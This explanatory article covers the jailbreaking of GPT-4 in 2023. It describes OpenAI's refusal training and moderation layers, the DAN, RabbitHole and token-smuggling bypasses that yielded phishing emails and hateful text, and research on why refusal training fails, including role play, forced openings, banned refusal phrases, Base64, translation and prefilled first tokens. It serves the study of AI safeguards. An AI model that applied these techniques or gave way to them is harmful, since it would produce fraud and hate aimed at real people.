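# Jailbreaking GPT-4 to write phishing emails and hateful text, and why patched filters are bypassed again

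## How GPT-4's safeguards worked and what a jailbreak is

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, after training it to refuse certain requests, including those for hateful writing and for help with crime. Within hours, people outside the company had got it to produce hateful text and phishing emails, which are messages that trick a reader into giving up a password or money. They got past its safeguards by rewording or staging their requests, which is called a *jailbreak*. OpenAI had put safeguards at several points, from the text GPT-4 learned from to the suspension of users' accounts, and they do not all stop the same things. The everyday name for them, a *content filter*, is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests a single screen between the user and the model.

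### From web text to chatbot

OpenAI first trained GPT-4, like other chat models, to predict the next word, using an enormous collection of web pages and licensed data. According to *GPT-4*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, the collection included correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, weak and strong reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies. To predict such varied text well, a model has to be able to continue all of it, so a model that can write a bank's letter to its customers can also write a fraudster's imitation of one.

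Engineers call the model at this stage a base model. It makes a poor assistant because it may answer a user's question or carry on with something far from what the user wanted. To bring its replies closer to what users want, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows. Human trainers write good replies to sample prompts, and the company fine-tunes the model to imitate them. The trainers then rank several of the model's own replies to one prompt from best to worst. OpenAI uses the rankings to train another network, the reward model, to predict how highly the average trainer would rate a given reply. Finally, GPT-4 generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts GPT-4 so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

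Most of what GPT-4 can do comes from the first stage. OpenAI reports in the same post that RLHF does not improve exam results and even lowers them unless engineers take care. It changes which abilities the model displays, and when. So training a model to refuse makes a scam email a less likely reply, but does not remove the model's ability to write one. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that attackers can target the fine-tuning itself to recover the capabilities it was meant to curb.

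### The safeguards in order

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing it. More than 50 outside experts took part in red teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, compares the released version with an early one that had few safeguards and produced hate speech when testers probed for it.

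OpenAI's earliest safeguard was to filter the training data. Before pre-training, it used classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text. OpenAI describes no such filter for other categories, so as far as the system card shows, almost all the safeguards against GPT-4 writing hate or fraud came at later stages.

Human rankings were the next step. OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals for certain classes of prompt, so the reward model learned to score a refusal above a fluent answer to a forbidden request. This is the basic form of *refusal training*. The model still behaved badly where the contractors' instructions had gaps, and in other areas it became too cautious and declined harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*.

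To steer GPT-4 more finely, OpenAI added what it calls a rule-based reward model, which was GPT-4 itself used as a classifier. The classifier received a reply, usually the prompt that had led to it, and a rubric written by people, and sorted the reply into one of the rubric's classes. A simple rubric might have four classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, a reply with disallowed content, and a safe answer. One rubric that OpenAI published has eighteen, and separates a bare apology from a refusal that gives reasons. The classification was then used in calculating the reward. GPT-4 earned reward for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that resembled them as closely as possible, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 did not refuse the permitted versions.

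During training, human rankers sometimes preferred replies that the rubric forbade. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting ranking data and tuned the weight of the rubric signal to overcome what the company calls "undesired preferences" of the reward model.

The prompts for all this came from user traffic, red teamers, existing datasets and the models themselves. OpenAI warns in a footnote that it designed and tested the safeguards mostly in English and from a US-centred point of view, and had not tested them robustly in other languages. It also paid people to try to get round the refusals and trained the model on the results. This made the model more robust, but OpenAI says it "does not fully solve the problem" of jailbreaks. The system card includes jailbreaks that worked on the finished model.

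The remaining safeguards lay outside GPT-4. A *moderation classifier* is a separate model that scores text and flags or blocks whatever seems to break the rules. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the one it offers outside developers. The main difficulty was that undesired text is rare. Only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled, or about one in 6,000, contained hateful threats. So in addition to a random sample, they had people label texts that the current classifier scored high or near one half, where it was least certain. This found up to 22 times more undesired text than random sampling alone, and they used the labels to train the next version.

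The resulting classifier covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Markov and colleagues define hateful content as text that threatens, insults or demeans people because of their group identity, and they exempt neutral mentions of a group and hate speech quoted for comment. Their taxonomy has no category for fraud or phishing. (OpenAI's internal monitoring used a wider suite of classifiers, whose categories the system card does not list. A later public model, omni-moderation, has more categories and accepts images as well, according to *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024).)

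Human reviewers checked that the automated classifiers were blocking the right things. When a user repeatedly sent prompts that broke the rules, OpenAI could warn the user, suspend the account temporarily or, in severe cases, ban it. Penalties for repeated violations come too late to stop the first forbidden reply, but they can still hinder someone who needs hundreds of tries or thousands of emails.

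### Two kinds of filter, two kinds of failure

People casually use "content filter" to mean both the refusals OpenAI trained into GPT-4 and the classifiers it ran alongside the model. The difference matters for understanding a bypass.

Refusal training changes GPT-4's own parameters, so it acts while the model is composing its reply. It fails when the wording of a request makes an answer more likely than a refusal. A moderation classifier scores a piece of text separately, and it fails when harmful text doesn't resemble any category it was trained to detect. If a request framed as fiction gets GPT-4 to write a racist tirade, the refusal training has failed, but a classifier may still catch the tirade because it looks like hate speech. A phishing email that politely asks the reader to confirm account details looks, on its own, like ordinary business correspondence, so a classifier with categories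 for hate and violence would have nothing to flag. Preventing phishing therefore depended much more on refusals than preventing hateful text did.

The layers also weren't fully independent. OpenAI used its moderation classifier to help sort the prompts for refusal training, and used GPT-4 to grade GPT-4's responses. The training could therefore miss a kind of request that the graders failed to recognise as harmful.

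### What the launch figures measured

At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the previous model, to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a public test named RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

An ordinary user would have noticed these improvements. In *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), GPT-4 answered one of 32 undisguised harmful requests (3%). But the 82% is relative to GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 still answered about 18 forbidden requests for every 100 that GPT-3.5 answered. The figure also comes from a set of test prompts, whereas an *adaptive attacker* observes how a defence responds, including what it refuses, and changes the attack accordingly.

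The toxicity figure reflects an attacker's situation even less. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had language models complete them. Most of the half-sentences are innocuous, because the aim was to measure how often a model produces abusive text without being asked to, for instance in an autocomplete tool. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automated tool that counts a comment as toxic if it is so insulting or unreasonable that others would probably quit the conversation. A well-written phishing email is not toxic by that definition.

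An average over such prompts also hides a lot of variation. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the March 2023 versions of both models on the same dataset but counted differently, checking whether at least one of 25 completions for each prompt was toxic.

| Share of prompts with at least one toxic completion in 25 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocuous prompts, ordinary instructions | 1.2% | 0.3% |
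| Toxic prompts, ordinary instructions | 32% | 31% |
| Innocuous prompts, hostile instructions | 99% | 100% |
| Toxic prompts, hostile instructions | 98% | 100% |

GPT-4 was hardly better than its predecessor on toxic prompts, although OpenAI's average shows a ninefold improvement. The 0.73% and 31% figures differ partly because the first is a rate per completion and the second is the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25. If every completion had the same independent 0.73% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0073)²⁵, or about 17%. The chance over 25 completions is the relevant measure for someone who wants one hateful paragraph, because they can generate that many.

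The bottom half of the table shows the results with hostile instructions, which told the model, among other things, to disregard OpenAI's policy and to prefer offensive language. With these in place, the model produced toxic text for every prompt within 25 tries. Wang and colleagues put the instructions partly in the system message, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation. In its launch post, OpenAI called system messages the easiest way to jailbreak the model.

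### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and success rates

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak by starting from a prompt P that requests something the model is trained to refuse. In their example, P asks which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. The attacker sends a modified prompt P′ instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P, and fails if the model refuses. If the model misinterprets P′ or goes off topic, they mark the outcome as unclear.

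Under this definition, a clumsy phishing email counts as much as a convincing one, because the aim is to measure whether the attack overcame the model's refusal. The definition also limits the attacker to typing in the chat window, without access to the model's parameters, the ability to edit the message history, or control of the system message. On a strict reading, this excludes the hostile system messages of *DecodingTrust*, though OpenAI calls them jailbreaks too. The broader usage is the common one, but a developer who can write the system message has more control over the model than someone typing into ChatGPT, so results from one setting can't be assumed to hold in the other.

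People often confuse jailbreaking with *prompt injection*. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the second term, objects to this. He explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases, because both arise from mixing trusted and untrusted content. His definitions, reproduced on the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, make that mixing essential to prompt injection. A jailbreak attacks the safety measures built into a model, while a prompt injection attacks an application by inserting hostile text among its developer's instructions.

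The most important kind in practice is what NIST calls indirect prompt injection. For example, a stranger might send instructions for an AI assistant to a user who has the assistant summarise their email. The model receives instructions and data through a single channel, so it may carry out the stranger's instructions. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants the forbidden text. An attack can combine the two, as when a stranger's message contains a jailbreak, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Cutting a model off from outside documents would end indirect injection but do nothing about a user who asks for a phishing email in a roundabout way.

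Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its *attack success rate*, the share of forbidden requests, or of attempts, that end in a forbidden answer. If an attacker sends 100 forbidden requests ten times each, and each request gets through once, the success rate is 10% counted by attempts and 100% counted by requests. Researchers also differ over who or what grades the answers, how to count unclear ones, and whether the attacker may switch methods after a refusal. Wei and colleagues report rates for single methods and a combined rate that counts a request as successful if any of 28 methods works on it.

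## The 2023 demonstrations: phishing emails and hateful text from GPT-4

The best-known early bypass of GPT-4 was published on 15 March 2023, the day after the model's release, in *GPT-4 Jailbreak and Hacking via RabbitHole attack, Prompt injection, Content moderation bypass*, a blog post by Adversa AI, which sells security testing of AI systems. The company's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, and his team first tried DAN, the most popular jailbreak at the time, but it failed. They then got GPT-4 to write hateful text about gay people and to draft phishing emails. The post did not report a success rate.

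### DAN and its failure on GPT-4

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character bound by no rules. The user then asks the character for text that ChatGPT would otherwise refuse to write. A college student who gave reporters only the name Walker posted the first version on Reddit in December 2022. According to Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, he tested it for about an hour and a half and wanted a neutral ChatGPT that simply ignored its restrictions, while other users were building deliberately evil versions. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) recounts that ChatGPT, playing DAN, blamed the CIA for the Kennedy assassination and offered thoughts on Hitler, a subject it would normally decline to discuss.

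Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was blocking it, though the company declined to comment on DAN. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered each new version. By February 2023, telling ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, so the writer of DAN 5.0 added a game. ChatGPT lost points whenever it dropped the character, and at zero it would supposedly cease to exist. The threat was empty, since users can't switch ChatGPT off, but many reported that it worked. The Washington Post explains that giving in is a plausible way for a text to continue after a death threat, so the threat could work even if ChatGPT feared nothing.

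By the time OpenAI released GPT-4, the series had reached DAN 8.0. Adversa AI found this version "exceptionally effective" on GPT-3.5 but useless on GPT-4. A likely reason is that OpenAI had seen DAN before. OpenAI reports that it used data from people's use of earlier models to make GPT-4 less susceptible to jailbreaks, and by then DAN had been on a public forum for three months. This is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't mention DAN by name, but it fits the later success of prompts that OpenAI had not seen.

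### Adversa AI's test

Polyakov's team wrote its own prompt, which it named RabbitHole. The prompt combined new tricks with some from an article about ChatGPT that the company had published before DAN existed. It gave GPT-4 a fictional role that it had to stay in, put moral pressure on the model by making it responsible for the consequences if it didn't help, and requested harmful material together with harmless material. The company says the combination worked after a "few tries".

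With small changes, the same prompt produced the text about gay people and the phishing emails. GPT-4 put the hateful part of the former in brackets. The company pointed out that a simple program could therefore extract it automatically, which would help someone who wanted to produce such text in bulk.

The technology magazine Wired reported on the episode in April 2023. A digest of its article on a website for security researchers, SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, adds that Polyakov got GPT-4 to support violence. This is the weakest of the three results. The prompt in Adversa AI's post describes an invented world where violence is the only way to solve problems. A model that endorses violence within that world is following the user's premise, which is roughly what a novelist would want. The fictional frame makes much less difference to a phishing email, because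 a user can copy the email out of the conversation and send it to someone who never sees the story around it.

Accounts differ on how long this took. Adversa AI's post gives the time as one hour at the top and a few hours further down. *Universal LLM Jailbreak*, the company's post from the following month, gives two hours, and the Wired digest gives "a couple of hours". The discrepancy suggests that nobody kept careful records, but all of these figures are short compared with the six months OpenAI had spent on safety work.

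The company published selected examples without reporting how many requests it tried or how many GPT-4 refused, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the post. It also had a commercial reason to make the results look dramatic, since the same page invites readers to book a demonstration of its testing platform. It didn't test whether the emails would deceive anyone, which would have meant sending them to people.

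Still, the central claim was only that some rewording could get GPT-4 to write what it had been trained to refuse. One genuine example is enough to establish that, however many attempts failed first. It was still unclear whether the example was genuine, and the best evidence on that came from OpenAI.

### The jailbreaks OpenAI printed

OpenAI's system card includes two jailbreaks of the finished GPT-4, with the model's replies. In one, the user told GPT-4 to answer every question twice, once as ChatGPT and once as a character who always did the opposite. The user then asked for reasons to keep Asian children out of a school and supplied an insult as the first. In a single reply, GPT-4 refused as ChatGPT and then, as the other character, completed the list with more racial stereotypes and added a note that the list went against its programming. The refusal means that the training did cover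 this request.

The other jailbreak used a system message that told GPT-4 to hold the views of an incel, supposedly for academic purposes. (Incels are an online subculture of men who blame women for their own lack of sexual partners.) When the user then asked about women, GPT-4 replied with a paragraph of misogynist claims. The result is milder than the racist list because GPT-4 attributed the claims to incels and did not quite assert them itself. But OpenAI calls the technique "one of the most effective methods" of breaking the model at the time. OpenAI had opened system messages only to developers, so ordinary ChatGPT users could not yet use the technique, but it promised them system messages soon.

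A third example involved no jailbreak. One of the prompts OpenAI uses to compare the early and released versions of GPT-4 openly asks for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not remove. The early version suggested several euphemisms. The released version gave a shorter answer, one stilted sentence expressing dislike of Jews, but it still did what the user wanted.

OpenAI says it cherry-picked these examples, so they don't establish a success rate either. But its incentives were the opposite of Adversa AI's. A company launching a product has little to gain from exaggerating how easily the product produces racist text, or from faking screenshots of it.

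The system card contains no phishing jailbreak, so it supports that half of Adversa AI's claim less directly, but it does contain evidence that GPT-4 could write phishing emails. Before the release, security experts tested the model on social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. When they supplied background knowledge about a target, GPT-4 drafted realistic messages, and one expert used it to write tailored emails to a company's employees. It was worse at listing possible targets and using recent information, and OpenAI concluded that it was not a ready-made upgrade for people who already did this work. OpenAI then trained it to refuse malicious requests of this kind. Adversa AI therefore only needed to get past a refusal, and a type of trick that worked for racist lists probably worked at least sometimes for emails.

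Another security company, Check Point, reported something similar on the same day. Check Point Research (2023) described five ways criminals might use GPT-4 and found that some of its restrictions were easy to circumvent. One of the five was writing phishing emails that impersonated a bank, according to *Check Point finds potential cybercrime scenarios in ChatGPT4* (Sharma, 2023). The two reports came from separate tests, but they share a bias because both companies sell security products.

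### Jailbreak Chat and the first count

People with no product to sell were also trying to jailbreak GPT-4. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, had set up a website called Jailbreak Chat early in 2023. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how he filled it with his own prompts and others from Reddit and other forums, and let visitors add more and vote on how well they worked. Unlike Adversa AI, Albert therefore had a fixed list of attacks to run against the new model.

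Albert published the closest thing to a count from launch week in *Report #4* of his newsletter, on 16 March. He tried all of the site's roughly 70 jailbreaks on GPT-4 and called only seven high-quality. Most of the others still produced swearing or mildly offensive jokes but failed on serious requests, such as instructions for building a weapon. Albert had doubted OpenAI's claim of an 82% improvement over GPT-3.5, but after his test he decided that the company was "pretty much on the money".

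The two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted the answers GPT-4 gave to a set of forbidden requests, whereas Albert counted jailbreaks and judged for himself which ones succeeded. His prompts had been written for earlier models, so his result, about one in ten, is the share of old jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-4. It doesn't measure how hard it was to invent a new one. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer also needs only one working prompt, and seven were available on a public website.

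A new jailbreak appeared within hours. Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, had found a way to hide a forbidden request inside a programming task. The user asks for help with some code and then for a sample of the code's output, which is the forbidden text. Hobbyists call this token smuggling, after the word fragments, or tokens, that a language model processes. Albert adapted the idea for ChatGPT and said on the evening of 16 March that it got round the filters "every time".

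Kumar gave his prompts to the technology site Motherboard, and Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* lists some of the results, including an argument for deporting Mexicans and an explanation of why atheists are immoral. But Kumar said that his method did not easily produce hate speech against minorities, especially LGBTQ people, and he credited OpenAI for that. Adversa AI had obtained this kind of text a day or so earlier by another method. Both accounts can be true, because GPT-4 may resist one method but not another on the same subject. Testing with a single method can therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

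In Freethink's *How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch*, Albert says that simple role play had worked really well on GPT-3.5 but did not work so well on GPT-4, so jailbreaks had to be more complex. He overstated this when he told Motherboard that GPT-4 no longer allowed role-play jailbreaks, since OpenAI's opposite character is one, and so is part of RabbitHole. On 18 March he published two jailbreaks that placed the forbidden answer inside a story within a story. According to Metz, the prompt with the highest score on Albert's site worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Albert had calculated the scores from tests on GPT-3.5. The new safeguards therefore made jailbreaks for GPT-4 harder to write, but once someone had posted one, everyone else could copy it.

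### The "universal" jailbreak of April 2023

On 13 April, Adversa AI published a prompt that it called universal because one template worked on chatbots from several developers: GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing and Anthropic's Claude. Researchers now usually reserve the term *universal jailbreak* for a single strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Adversa AI's test provides very little evidence of universality in that sense, because the company asked only how to start a car without its key and, on Bing, how to make an illegal drug.

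The template turned the answer into a dialogue between characters, so that the model was writing a story. It also split the forbidden topic into parts that looked harmless separately and left the model to join them. Adversa AI added the split because it believed that a filter was blocking prompts with suspicious keywords. This was a guess, since someone outside OpenAI sees only that the request has failed and can't easily tell whether a separate classifier or the model's own refusal training stopped it.

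The results of the "universal" template varied between chatbots. It worked on GPT-4 and Bard without changes. Claude had withstood many tricks that easily got past ChatGPT's restrictions, and the company praised Anthropic's work, but the new template worked on Claude too. Bing needed a follow-up request for more detail. Bing would also explain how to start the car without any jailbreak, so its answer was no evidence of a bypass. The company therefore added the drug question, which Bing refused to answer when asked plainly but answered when the company used the template.

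Adversa AI acknowledged that information about starting cars is easy to find online. It argued that its examples were deliberately mild and that the underlying weakness was what mattered, because businesses would soon connect the same models to important decisions. The argument is reasonable, but the car example doesn't show that the jailbreak would also work for a question about weapons. A model that answers a mild forbidden question may still refuse a serious one, as Albert had found with most of his 70 prompts.

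The template no longer worked on ChatGPT, Bard or Bing when a reporter tried it for PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot*, although another public jailbreak partly worked on ChatGPT. Kumar's prompts had also stopped working properly within a week of his giving them to Motherboard. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Metz to expect "sort of a race", in which some jailbreaks stop working and people find new ones. In a May 2026 article in The Spokesman-Review, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, similarly said that determined people can still bypass the safeguards, sometimes without much effort.

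### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not dispute the demonstrations. On 16 March its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. *Report #5* (Albert, 2023) reproduces the message. Brockman expected the stakes to rise a lot over time, and said OpenAI was considering a bounty programme, which would pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, or a network of red teamers. Some people who had tested GPT-4 before its release also wanted more outside scrutiny. Vice reports that Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on the official red team, called red teaming incredibly important but feared it was "far from sufficient".

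People agreed less about whether hobbyists should publish what they found. Albert argued that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would discover more than ten researchers in a laboratory, and that it was better to find weaknesses now than later in a much more powerful model. Heather Frase, another member of the red team, told Freethink that it was safest to inform the company first and go public only if it did nothing, since immediate publication gives criminals a head start. Accounts differ on what Albert and Kumar did. Freethink reported that they told OpenAI about their jailbreaks and posted them after weeks of silence. Albert wrote that Kumar had tried to contact the company weeks earlier, but he also defended not sharing such prompts with OpenAI first. In either case, the weeks of waiting must have begun before GPT-4 came out, because the token-smuggling jailbreak was public two days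 after the release. OpenAI may therefore have had the chance to learn of the technique before it launched the model.

A spokesperson told Metz in April that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from the results, but that the usual penalties for repeated violations, up to a ban, still applied. Outside testers could collect a few striking screenshots with little risk. But measuring a success rate required sending hundreds of forbidden requests, which could get their accounts banned unless they had an arrangement with OpenAI.

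## Why refusal training gives way

By April 2023 hobbyists had a public collection of prompts that worked on GPT-4, most of them found by trial and error. Wei and colleagues attributed the prompts' success to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models. *Competing objectives* occur when a model's training to be helpful and continue text fluently conflicts with its training to refuse. *Mismatched generalization* occurs when a model can handle kinds of input that its refusal training never covered. If they are right, jailbreaks are a predictable result of the training method, and blocking one prompt doesn't fix the weakness that made it work.

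### Competing objectives

Continuing the text fluently, doing what the user asks and refusing forbidden requests don't conflict on most prompts. They do conflict when a user plainly asks for a phishing email, but the model usually refuses, because trainers have shown it many requests of that form. A jailbreak has to make refusing a worse continuation than it would otherwise be.

One way is to ask the model to open its reply with an innocent-sounding, enthusiastic sentence. Wei and colleagues suggest that this works in two steps. The model writes the sentence, because the instruction is harmless and training penalises refusals of harmless instructions. Then it has to carry on from there. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and on everything already written, so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

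P(reply | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

In the text the model learned from, people who have just agreed enthusiastically seldom refuse in the next sentence. So once a response opens with enthusiastic agreement, the model is likely to continue with an answer rather than a refusal.

Another way is to forbid the usual phrases of apology and refusal. If the model complies, the words that normally begin a refusal become less likely, so it opens the reply differently and continues from that opening. Even a rule about style can have this effect. A ban on long words, for instance, excludes the formal phrasing that a model has learned to use when refusing.

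Role play belongs here too. DAN had ChatGPT begin its answers with the character's name. After that label, the fitting continuation is something the character would say. The same idea would explain why GPT-4, in OpenAI's system card, refused a racist request as ChatGPT and then granted it as an opposite character. The prompt had arranged for a second beginning. Fictional framing works similarly, because a story that has introduced a swindler at his desk calls for the letter he is writing. (It may also exploit mismatched generalization, if the refusal training contained few stories.)

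It might seem that OpenAI could simply have made refusal outweigh everything else. Wei and colleagues reply that the conflict is built into the quantity that training maximises. They point to the method OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. In outline, it maximises

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text),

where β and γ are weights that the engineers choose. The last two terms stop the model from losing its general abilities while it learns to please the human raters. But they also penalise changes that would make refusals more absolute at the expense of fluent text, so the model trades safety against fluency even during its safety training. This doesn't prove that no choice of weights would be good enough. It does make it unlikely that a developer could get rid of the conflict without paying for it in usefulness.

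### Mismatched generalization

Pre-training covers a far wider range of text than refusal training does. For example, the web contains Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and a large model that has seen enough of it learns to read it. The model's training to follow instructions then carries over to encoded ones, although nobody set out to teach it that. The examples of refusal are probably almost all in ordinary prose, so the model can read and carry out an encoded request for something forbidden but has never learned to refuse it.

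The same reasoning applies to simple ciphers, deliberate misspellings, mild synonyms for a sensitive word, and requests for an answer in an unusual format. Kumar's token smuggling, which hid the request in a programming task, is another example. Wei and colleagues remark that the range of such disguises is vast, and a developer can't list them all in advance.

Translation is the simplest way to disguise a request, and OpenAI had tested its safeguards mostly in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on three small models whose parameters are public. They translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and used an automated classifier to estimate the share that each model complied with. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Google's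 Gemma 2 9B complied with far fewer in most languages, including 0.4% in English, but still complied with 56.6% in Yoruba.

Researchers still distinguish between competing objectives and mismatched generalization. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 earlier jailbreak detectors by the attacks they can handle. It lists 18 as able to handle competing objectives but only ten as able to handle mismatched generalization.

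### The experiment

Wei and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in late April and early May 2023. They started with 32 harmful requests. They took half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, using every example from its evaluation of the model, and adapted the other half from Anthropic's red teaming. The subjects included hate speech, offensive jokes, social engineering and fraud. Because the companies had used such examples in their safety work, the models should have been especially good at refusing these requests.

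Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods on each request, including the unmodified request as a control, four popular prompts from Albert's Jailbreak Chat, and methods they had built from one or both of the two principles. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each result reflects a single attempt. The researchers read and labelled the replies themselves, and counted a success only if a reply was both harmful and on topic.

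| Share of the 32 requests answered | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the simple tricks worked on no more than half of the requests to GPT-4. Combinations of tricks did much better. The best one, which exploited both weaknesses, succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and a similar one succeeded on 84% with Claude.

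Attacks written while looking at 32 requests may work only on those 32. Wei and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 generate more requests, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the data. The three methods they tried on them did about as well as before. The best one worked on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude, and at least one of the three worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

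To test why these methods work, Wei and colleagues changed the supposed cause and left the rest of the prompt alone. GPT-4 answered 22% of the 32 requests when the prompt asked for the enthusiastic opening, and 6% when it asked for a greeting instead. It answered 25% when the prompt's rules forbade refusal phrases, and 0% when they encouraged apologies and disclaimers instead.

The percentages look more precise than they are, because they represent only seven requests against two and eight against none. By Fisher's exact test, a gap of seven to two would turn up by chance about 15% of the time if the opening made no difference. A gap of eight to none would turn up about 0.5% of the time if forbidding phrases made no difference. The evidence about forbidden phrases is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence about openings is weak on its own, though later work on other models supports it.

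The encoding results suggest the two weaknesses can reinforce each other. GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests when only the request was in Base64, 6% when only the reply was, and 34% when both were. Wei and colleagues infer that whether GPT-4 refuses depends partly on what it has already written. A reply that begins in Base64 doesn't look like the start of a refusal or of anything else the refusal training covered.

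### Claude's role-play refusals and GPT-4's encodings

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on it, including those that worked on GPT-4. Their results table has a small exception, a prompt combining role play with a forced rant, which succeeded on three of the 32 requests (9%). The same prompt succeeded on half of the requests with GPT-4.

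The training worked against role-play prompts, but it did not make Claude safe, because at least one other method succeeded for each of the 32 requests. It also caused over-refusal, so that under the role-play prompts Claude declined even a harmless control question whose answer was a unicorn. This suggests that Claude had learned to refuse a form of prompt, whatever the prompt asked for. A developer can block one form this way, but it will lose some legitimate uses, and attackers can switch to another form.

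GPT-3.5 almost never answered requests encoded in Base64, because it could not read them. In 91% of cases its reply was neither a refusal nor an answer. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered about a third of the requests. It was safer than GPT-3.5 against role play but more vulnerable to encoding, because its refusal training had not caught up with its new ability. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, an argument that applies equally to separate filters.

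They admit that they had only "indirect confirmation" of this. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither their models' parameters nor their training data, so outsiders can't check whether the refusal training lacked encoded requests, or look at what happens inside GPT-4 when an attack succeeds. Wei and colleagues designed most of their attacks from the two principles, so the attacks' success shows that the principles are useful to an attacker but doesn't rule out other causes. More direct evidence has come from models that anyone can download and inspect.

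### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared a Llama 2 model and a Gemma model with their base versions. Using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, they measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed at each position in the answer. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so refusal training had mainly changed how replies begin.

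A second test shows how much a reply depends on its opening words. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when asked plainly, as judged by GPT-4. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with a polite refusal, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing. Attackers exploit the fact that a reply tends to continue as it began, but the same tendency also provides most of the protection against them.

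The arithmetic of the product above explains why training can stop there. Take a harmful reply h with the first token h₁:

P(h | prompt) = P(h₁ | prompt) × P(rest of h | prompt, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero and the model looks safe in tests, even if the second factor is still close to one. If an attacker can supply h₁, the attack's chance of success depends only on the second factor.

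Qi and colleagues found that ordinary training does little to change that second factor. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

It was therefore easy to get the safety-trained Llama 2 to produce harmful text. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful text for 42% of the instructions, and when given 40 tokens, for 57%. Someone running a downloaded model can insert such an opening directly, and in 2024 Anthropic's developer interface for Claude also allowed this. A user in an ordinary chat window can only ask the model to begin that way, as Wei and colleagues did.

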